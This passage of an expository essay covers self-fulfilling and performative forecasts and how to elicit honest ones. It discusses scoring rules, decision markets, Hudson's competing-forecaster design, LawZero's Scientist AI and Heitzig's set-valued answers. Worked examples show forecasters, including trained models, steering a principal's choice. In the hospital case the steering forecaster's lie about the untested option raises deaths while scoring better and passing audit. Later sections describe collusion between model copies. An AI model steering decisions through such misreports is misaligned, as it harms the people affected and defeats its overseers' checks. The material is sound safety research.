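4. In the graph, Y ⊥ F | A.

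If the response separates the forecast from the outcome in the graph, the quantity being forecast does not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster can report it. If the graph contains a route around the response, one can always construct a model in which the forecast defeats itself along that route. The theorem therefore describes what the graph alone guarantees. A particular model with such a route may still have a correct forecast, for example because people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast.

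The separation can also fail when a hidden common cause affects both the reaction and the outcome. Suppose officials weigh the forecast against private reports from hospitals. If they leave the schools open despite an alarming forecast, the reports were probably reassuring, so an epidemic is less likely than if they had left the schools open after a mild forecast. The agency would have to condition on the reports as well as the officials' decision.

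Separation also makes retraining easier. If every response sometimes occurs, the outcomes that follow each response have the same distribution whichever model is in use, so a single retraining with enough data produces the correct conditional forecasts. Further retraining does not change them.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it, so no single forecast is self-consistent. The conditional forecasts of 90% and 20% are correct. But if the hospital chooses the option with the lower predicted mortality, it tests only one of them, and a forecaster can exploit this.

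| | Honest forecaster | Steering forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mortality without extra care | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted mortality with extra care | 20% | 95% |
| Hospital's choice | Extra care | No extra care |
| Actual mortality | 20% | 90% |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The false forecast raises the death rate from 20% to 90%, and it improves the forecaster's score because deaths are easier to predict at 90% than at 20%. An auditor would find nothing wrong, since the forecaster predicted 90% mortality and 90% of the patients died.

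Even the forecast that the principal checks can be wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. The principal takes the weaker option only if the forecast for it is at least 40% and the forecast for the stronger option is at most 40%. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 40% for both leads the principal to take the weaker option and expects a penalty of 0.21, although both forecasts are wrong.

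In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem is general. They considered a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast and scores a single forecaster with a symmetric rule, one that doesn't depend on which outcomes are good or bad. No such rule can ensure that the forecaster always does best by revealing the best action and its true probabilities.

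Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for principals who may respond to forecasts in any way. No standard scoring rule, such as the Brier score, always makes honest forecasting the best strategy, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the principal's response. This remains true if the principal sometimes picks an action at random.

### Paying for honest conditional forecasts

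The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each possible action, and a rule for choosing an action based on the forecasts. In Hanson's version, the organisers cancel all bets on the actions they don't take.

Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how a trader can manipulate such a market. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but a trader believes that A's chance is really 70%. If the trader only corrects A's forecast, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the trader is rewarded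 for correcting A's forecast. The trader therefore steers the manager towards the developer whom the market has misjudged, whether or not that developer's work is easier to predict.

Their remedy is for the principal to choose at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the principal takes action a with probability d(a), the expected score is

the sum over all actions of d(a) × S(a)/d(a) = the sum over all actions of S(a),

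where S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for action a. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the hospital gives each patient the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The steering forecaster expects about 0.81, because the false 95% now counts in full.

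This requires the hospital to deny extra care to one patient in a hundred and to multiply the scores for those patients by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that full honesty requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, and that the principal's maximum payment grows without limit as any of those chances approaches zero. They also concede that a promise to choose at random isn't credible, because a manager who knows which developer is faster will want to hire that one. A promise to take a catastrophic action at random is even harder to believe.

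*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the need to choose actions at random by asking experts to forecast observable proxies for each action's consequences. The experts' scores don't depend on the decision, so the principal can take the action that looks best. This requires proxies that the principal can observe whatever they decide and that track the real consequences well.

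Another approach is to pay the forecaster more when the outcome is better for the principal. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. If the hospital pays 1 for each patient who survives, the honest forecaster expects 0.8 per patient and the steering forecaster expects 0.1. The weakness is that any forecast that favours extra care has the same expected payment of 0.8, even a false one that gives a 60% risk of death without extra care and 50% with it.

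Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. If the hospital knows that the survival rates of the two options differ by more than 0.5, it can add a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − Brier penalty). The honest forecaster then expects 1.22, the one who reports 60% and 50% expects about 1.18, and the steering forecaster expects about 0.56. But the principal has to assign a numerical value to every outcome, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe. The outcome might also change what the principal wants or can report.

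The principal can also leave the outcome's own randomness out of the score. Steering pays because it reduces the second term of the expected Brier penalty, (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term, called the divergence, measures only how far the forecast p is from the true probability q. The principal doesn't know q but can estimate the divergence from a group of similar cases. If n patients receive the same option and a share r of them die, the estimate is

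(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

If the forecast is 20% and three of ten patients die, this gives 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates average to the true divergence, even for groups as small as two patients.

In the hospital example, the honest forecaster then expects a penalty of zero. The steering forecaster also expects zero, because the 90% forecast is correct for the patients the hospital observes. The method removes the reward for steering but doesn't penalise it, unless the hospital uses each option some of the time.

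The divergence also helps with unconditional forecasts. Suppose the newspaper with the bank-run curve published one forecast for many similar banks, and its employer scored it by the estimated divergence. Its best choices would then be the three self-consistent forecasts, which would score equally well. It would no longer do best by announcing that a run was certain.

### Two forecasters in competition

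Hudson's design removes the randomness term without estimating it. Two forecasters predict the outcome of each action, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. Under the Brier score, if they report p₁ and p₂ for the chosen action and the true probability is q, the first forecaster's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. The game is zero-sum, so one forecaster gains what the other loses. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

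The principal also needs a rule for when forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main version, the principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The table applies this rule to the hospital, listing predicted mortality without extra care and then with it.

| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Hospital's choice | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
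| 90%, 95% | 90%, 20% | Extra care | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10%, 20% | 90%, 20% | No extra care | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who understates survival with extra care loses to an honest rival, because the hospital believes the rival and gives the extra care, which tests the false forecast. A forecaster who overstates survival without extra care can change the hospital's decision, but then loses too. If both understate survival with extra care, they each score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by forecasting honestly.

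Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only their own report.

Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong. Both forecasters could claim that mortality without extra care is 100% when it is really 90%, and under the Brier score neither would gain by correcting it. Under the logarithmic score, a rival could gain by predicting 19% mortality without extra care, which would lead the hospital to withhold it. The forecaster who predicted 100% would then receive an infinite penalty as soon as one patient survived.

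The principal can get honest forecasts for every action by always choosing an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. But real forecasters nearly always disagree slightly, so this rule would make the choice practically random. It is safer to choose at random among only the actions the principal is willing to take. The forecasts for those actions are then honest too, and the principal doesn't have to risk a catastrophic action.

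Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a symmetric scoring rule achieves this kind of honesty for every consistent set of preferences the principal might have, it must give each forecaster a proper score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from a term the forecaster can't influence. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't cover payments based on the principal's gains, because those aren't symmetric.

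### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the design on a simulated problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated principal chose actions at random, with a higher probability of choosing those whose forecasts looked better. Training took account of each forecast's effect on the principal's choice, so the models could learn to steer that choice.

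Hudson trained some models for accuracy alone and others in competition with either an identical copy or a second forecast from the same model with some of its units randomly switched off. Hudson then measured accuracy on the actions the principal took, accuracy across all eight actions, and how well the principal did.

The models trained for accuracy alone were the most accurate on the actions taken. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the principal did better. A developer who checked only the forecasts for the actions taken would therefore have picked the models that steered the principal's choices.

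In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as applying a stop-gradient to the forecast's effect on the choice. Competing against a slightly different forecast reduced it faster and further than the stop-gradient did.

The results held up when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two forecasters or the average of their forecasts. However, the simulated principal always chose partly at random, so the experiment didn't test the most distinctive claim, that the principal can take the best action every time. It also didn't test other ways a system might learn to steer, such as population-based training.

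### Unequal information and collusion

The proofs assume that both forecasters know the same true probabilities. The example of the two developers shows that when they don't, a forecaster can gain by reporting a false probability. Suppose that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B has 80%. Forecaster 1 knows this, but forecaster 2 believes that A's chance is only 50%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and they both score zero. But if forecaster 1 reports 81% for A, the manager hires A, who is the worse developer. Forecaster 1's report is wrong by 11 percentage points and forecaster 2's by 20, so forecaster 1 expects to gain 0.2² − 0.11² = 0.028.

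A smaller advantage wouldn't be enough. If forecaster 2 believed A's chance was 60%, the same lie would leave forecaster 1 about 0.002 worse off. So under this rule, steering is worthwhile only when the better-informed forecaster's advantage exceeds the error needed to change the decision.

Hudson leaves unequal information to future work but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. Randomly disabling units made the forecasts differ without leading to dishonesty. But those differences were random, so neither forecast had a lasting, exploitable advantage.

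Using one model for both forecasts makes collusion more of a concern. Forecasters can't raise their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. But if both understate the benefits of extra care, each scores the same as if both had been honest. Their only incentive to break that agreement is the chance to outscore each other, and two copies of one model might expect each other to make the same choice, which would remove that incentive. If they also preferred that the hospital withhold extra care, they could collude to discourage it without lowering their scores.

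A single forecaster with a stake in the decision can also have a reason to misreport. A forecaster who would gain more than about 0.5 from the hospital withholding extra care could profit by predicting 19% mortality without that care, despite the loss in accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care which action the principal takes. Hudson's design and the decision markets of Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their scores.

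### Reactions that nobody can list

Every conditional forecast depends on a list of responses, and if the list is vague, the forecast can still influence what people do. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dishes. A forecaster could get the diner to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal.

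More detailed options reduce this influence, and the principal doesn't need to compare them all directly. Hudson proves that the zero-sum design still works if the principal repeatedly splits the options into two groups and asks for forecasts about each group. Ten such comparisons are enough for 1,024 options.

Conditional forecasts help when one person makes the decision, but a public forecast can also change the behavior of people the principal doesn't control. Suppose the government has no power to order distancing. If the published forecast of many cases under "no order" is at least one half, people stay at home and the probability of many cases is 0.3. If the forecast is lower, they go out as usual and the probability is 0.9. No forecast for "no order" is correct, so the prophet's dilemma arises again within one of the listed responses.

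The agency can solve this by publishing one forecast for the case where people go out and another for the case where they stay at home. With ten such two-way reactions, it would need 1,024 forecasts, and some reactions leave no record that anyone could check. Leaving out weak reactions matters less. If together they can change the probability by at most two percentage points, omitting them makes the forecast wrong by at most two points.

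Conditioning helps least when the reaction is what people want to know. A newspaper could correctly report that a bank will almost certainly survive if 10% of depositors withdraw their money and almost certainly fail if 60% do. A depositor would still not know whether to withdraw, because that depends on what the others will do. If the newspaper then forecasts the share who will withdraw, depositors will react to that forecast.

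## Separating the predictor from the choice of answer

Depositors who want to know whether their bank will survive need a forecast that accounts for their reaction to it. When several such forecasts would come true, a capable system that chooses among them could use that choice to steer events. Two designs from 2026 still let the forecast influence events, but the predictor no longer chooses which forecast to give. In one, a separate program makes the choice using rules that people can inspect. The other reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule.

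### Predicting the effect of an announcement

Bengio and colleagues set out the theory behind the Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is developing. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the aim is to avoid systems that quietly acquire goals because developers trained them to imitate people and optimise outcomes. The Scientist AI's central component is a predictor, Q, which estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true.

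An earlier proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would have the predictor assume that its answer had no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. A second copy could then assess whether showing people the answer might do harm. The 2026 design asks about the influence directly. It uses

Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

the probability of y in situation x if the system announces q.

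The do() stops the predictor from treating the announcement as evidence about the bank's condition. As with the printer's error that put 0.9 beside a random bank, the announcement should change only the predictions about what happens afterwards. The predictor's answers for different values of q are therefore its estimate of the reaction function f.

Developers train the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its initial assumptions and a fixed set of data. Each value of q has one correct answer, even if f has several fixed points or none. Training must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its announcements. Developers therefore can't choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release, since that could favour versions that made events easier to predict. They can add outcomes that follow an announcement only to the data for a later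 training run.

### The program that chooses

The system still has to announce something. Bengio and colleagues want the announced number to match the predictor's estimate of what will happen once that number is public:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

This is the equation f(q) = q, with the predictor's estimate in place of f. The loop is now in an outer program, called the scaffold, which looks for a solution and announces it. If there are several solutions, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, which may include calibration on existing data, how closely each number satisfies the equation, and the predicted risk of harm.

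Suppose the predictor estimates the bank's curve correctly. The numbers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation exactly, so the scaffold needs another criterion to choose among them. If it minimises predicted harm, it announces 0.1. This is deliberate steering, but people can see the rule and object to it. The equation also limits the steering. Announcing 0 would lower the probability of a run further, to 0.081, but the scaffold can't announce 0 because it isn't a solution.

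Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest choosing the answer without considering its consequences, for example by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If that means the prediction closest to even odds, the scaffold would announce 0.6, and about 60% of such banks would suffer a run. Depositors would be much worse off than if it had announced 0.1, even though the rule doesn't aim at any outcome.

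The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if announcing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. If 20% of banks would suffer a run without a forecast, announcing 0.9 raises the log-odds by about 3.6 and announcing 0.6 raises them by about 1.8, while announcing 0.1 lowers them. A limit of 1 would block the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6.

If the equation has no solution, the scaffold can announce the number closest to the probability that would result from announcing it. Under the school-closing rule that number is 0.5, which closes the schools and lowers the probability of an epidemic to 0.1, a miss of 0.4. Announcing 0.499 would keep the schools open and make the probability 0.9, a miss of 0.401. The size of the miss alone therefore gives almost no reason to choose the announcement that makes an epidemic unlikely.

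### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior treats two futures alike if they are equally compatible with the initial assumptions and the past. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of a step up equals the announced probability as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct, as with the probabilistic truth-teller.

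A predictor with a goal could move the number to 10 without making a false forecast. It would announce a 0.75 probability of a step up whenever the number was below 10, and 0.25 whenever it was above. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't do this. If it announces 0.75 when the number is 5, it has to announce 0.25 when the number is −5, which tends to move the number further from 10. But it could still hold the number near 0 by announcing 0.75 below 0 and 0.25 above, since that rule treats up and down alike.

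A real predictor only approximates the posterior, so the paper's main theorem concerns imperfect ones. It calls a predictor dangerous if its announcements, even after the scaffold's safety check, raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. At any point in training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

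The proof takes a few lines, and its result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The paper assumes that C has a finite limit. It argues less formally that C is small, because nothing in the training points towards harm, and that R is tiny, because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. It acknowledges that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

A self-fulfilling forecast can do harm with much less coordination, since one announcement of 0.9 might start a bank run. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't cover such cases, and the paper excludes harm from honest, isolated mistakes. So the depositors' safety depends on how well the predictor estimates f and how the scaffold chooses an answer.

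### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes a rule that leaves the oracle no choice of answer. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities, and f now gives the probability that results from each set it might report. If the set has one member, this is the reaction to a single number, as before. If the set is empty (∅), the oracle gives no answer, and Heitzig calls the resulting probability the baseline.

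Requiring only that the resulting probability be somewhere in C is too weak, because the range from 0 to 1 would always qualify. For the bank, {0.1} and {0.9} would each qualify as well, so the oracle would still have to choose. Readers might also narrow the set, for example by reading that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 and deciding to believe 0.9.

Heitzig therefore considers every subset C′ that readers might settle on:

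F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

F(C) is the set of all probabilities that could result when readers narrow down the answer C. The answer is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that however readers narrow C down, the resulting probability is in C, and every probability in C can result this way.

Such a set always exists, however people react. Enlarging C adds subsets and removes none, so it can never remove anything from F(C), which makes F an increasing function. In *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, Tarski (1955) proved that every increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of the range from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice, with unions as the least upper bounds and intersections as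 the greatest lower bounds. The result is called the Knaster–Tarski theorem because Tarski and Bronisław Knaster had proved a version for sets in 1927.

To prove this for sets, call C closed under reactions if F(C) ⊆ C, and let L be the intersection of all such sets. At least one exists, since the whole range from 0 to 1 is closed under reactions.

1. L is part of every set C that is closed under reactions, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C.
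2. F(L) is therefore part of all these sets, and so part of their intersection: F(L) ⊆ L.
3. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L). So F(L) is also closed under reactions, which means that L ⊆ F(L).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give F(L) = L. Every other fixed point is closed under reactions, so it contains L.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, which requires a continuous reaction and doesn't single out one fixed point, this theorem allows any jumps and identifies the smallest fixed point. The rule doesn't favor high or low probabilities, because it depends only on which sets contain which others.

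### Building the answer step by step

The oracle can find the smallest answer by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first stage contains only the baseline. The second adds the reaction to the baseline, and each later stage adds the reactions to every subset of the stage before. The first five stages can have up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members.

Sometimes no finite number of stages is enough. Suppose depositors react to the top of the reported set as they would to a single number, and the baseline is 0.65. The stages add 0.660, 0.672 and so on, approaching 0.9 without reaching it. The top of the infinite set is therefore 0.9, and the reaction to that is also 0.9, which is not in the set. Heitzig solves this by requiring sets to include their limits. If the reaction changes continuously with the set, adding the limits completes the answer. Otherwise the process may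 have to continue past infinitely many stages, as Kripke's construction can. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves Tarski's theorem using sequences of this kind.

Heitzig's main example is the startup whose founder and investors both read the oracle's answer. Three single numbers are self-consistent: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated forecasts move towards 0.1 or 0.9 and away from 0.8. The baseline is 0.4. For a set with midpoint m and width w,

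f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g is the reaction to a single number. Wider sets unsettle the founder and pull the probability towards 0.4.

The first stage is {0.4}. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, so the second stage is {0.31, 0.4}. The third adds 0.23, the reaction to 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the reaction to both numbers together. The final answer contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4. It does not include 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below 0.8 and the reactions produce lower numbers from there.

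Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the startup, this set is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

Scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also studies oracles that may report only intervals. A theorem gives the smallest answer under two conditions:

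- The reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises.
- The reaction to an interval is never outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it.

The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent number that repeated forecasts would reach from there.

Suppose the bank has a baseline of 0.2 and depositors react to an interval's midpoint. Repeated forecasts fall from 0.2 towards 0.1, so the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.2". A counterfactual oracle would report 0.2, and an oracle that kept correcting its published forecast would end up at 0.1.

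For the startup, the smallest interval is 0.1 to 0.4, even though the formula breaks the second condition for some intervals near 1. By the same formula, the startup has a 22% chance of success if the oracle announces this interval and a 41% chance if it announces the even-handed answer. The founder stands to gain $200,000 or lose $100,000, so going ahead has an expected loss of about $33,000 in the first case and an expected gain of about $23,000 in the second. The designers have a great deal of discretion in picking the rule, although the oracle has none in applying it.

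### The liar and the truth-teller as sets

The same method applies to the paradoxes if the reaction depends on a set's midpoint m. For π, the probabilistic liar, f is 1 if m is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If π has no probability, then its probability is not at least 1/2, so π is true, f(∅) = 1, and the first stage is {1}. Announcing 1 leads to 0, so the second stage is {0, 1}. The subsets of {0, 1} lead only to 0 or 1, so the process stops there.

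For the probabilistic truth-teller, f is m itself. If the baseline is a, the first stage is {a}. The reaction to a is a, so the smallest answer is also {a}. Every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent, so the even-handed answer is the whole range. The table also includes η, the sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is at least 1/2.

| Case | Baseline | Smallest answer | Result if announced | Even-handed answer | Result if announced |
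|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 1 | {0, 1} | 0 | {0, 1} | 0 |
| School-closing rule | 0.9 | {0.1, 0.9} | 0.1 | {0.1, 0.9} | 0.1 |
| η | 0 | {0} | 0 | {0, 1} | 1 |
| Probabilistic truth-teller | a | {a} | a | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Bank, intervals only | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.48 |

Under the school-closing rule, the set contains the same two probabilities that a pair of conditional forecasts would, but it doesn't show which one applies if the schools close.

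Kripke's construction also builds up to a least fixed point, but the two methods order their answers differently. Kripke's starts with the full range from 0 to 1 and can only narrow it, while Heitzig's starts with the empty set and can only enlarge it. The truth-teller therefore remains undecided at Kripke's least fixed point, while Heitzig's smallest answer gives it a single number.

That number comes entirely from the baseline. In Leap, the baseline *a* is a fact about the world, the chance that the man gets across if he has no opinion about the jump. For a sentence whose probability is whatever people believe it is, someone has to stipulate *a*. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) explains a similar stipulation in Kripke's other fixed points, which count sentences such as the truth-teller as true because the construction assumes so from the start. The even-handed variant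 starts with every self-consistent number, which brings back the whole range.

A set can also answer the sentence ρ, which caused trouble for credal sets. Suppose an event happens exactly when some member of the announced set is below 1/2. The empty set has no members, so the baseline is 0. The first stage is {0}, the second is {0, 1}, and later stages are the same. When the oracle announces {0, 1}, the event is certain to happen, and the announcement is correct because 1 is in the set. But anyone who knows the rule can then be certain of the event, so {0, 1} doesn't describe what they should believe. Strong self-consistency ensures that the public answer is correct, but it doesn't give a fully informed person an attitude they can keep.

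### Baselines, width and untested reactions

A small error in the baseline can greatly change the answer. If the bank's baseline is 0.59, the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.59", and the probability of a run becomes 0.29. If the baseline is 0.61, it reports "0.61 to 0.9", and the probability becomes 0.78. Heitzig thinks the oracle should leave out equilibria that repeated forecasts wouldn't reach from the baseline, but near 0.6, identifying them requires a very precise estimate of the baseline. The baseline can also be hard to define, because investors who hear that an oracle declined to answer may suspect bad news.

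Answers can also be too wide to use. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer covers everything from 0 to 1 only if every other strongly self-consistent answer does too. But an oracle limited to intervals would have to give the whole range from 0 to 1 for π. The startup's interval, 0.1 to 0.4, includes the founder's break-even point of one third, so she can't use it to decide whether to go ahead. The oracle could calculate that announcing the interval will lead to a probability of 0.22, but if it also announced 0.22, people would react to that.

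Both designs depend on estimating reactions to announcements that nobody makes. If the oracle uses whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals and more than 10³⁰ possible sets, and each announcement reveals the reaction to only one of them. Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem, and Fornasiere and colleagues say the same about predicting what would happen if the system gave a different answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding data from small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes to the training data. This could teach a predictor that announcements have effects, but it might reveal little about how one bank's depositors would react to a particular number.

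Heitzig suggests combining the designs. A predictor would estimate f for any set, a separate search would find the smallest answer, and developers would score the predictor only on its estimate for the set the system announced. Ordinary scoring rules would then work, because the predictor's estimate is a single number even though the announcement is a set.

Some errors would never show up in those scores. Suppose a predictor overestimates the probability of a run after every forecast below 0.9, so that 0.9 seems to be the only self-consistent number. A scaffold without a safety check announces 0.9, and 90% of the banks suffer a run, as predicted. A scaffold with a safety check stays silent, and 20% of them do. In both cases, nobody finds out that announcing 0.1 would have reduced the figure to 10%. The steering forecaster at the hospital exploited the same gap by lying about the option the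 hospital then didn't test. Training that ignores consequences removes the reward for such a lie, but an honest mistake about an untested announcement would be just as hard to detect.
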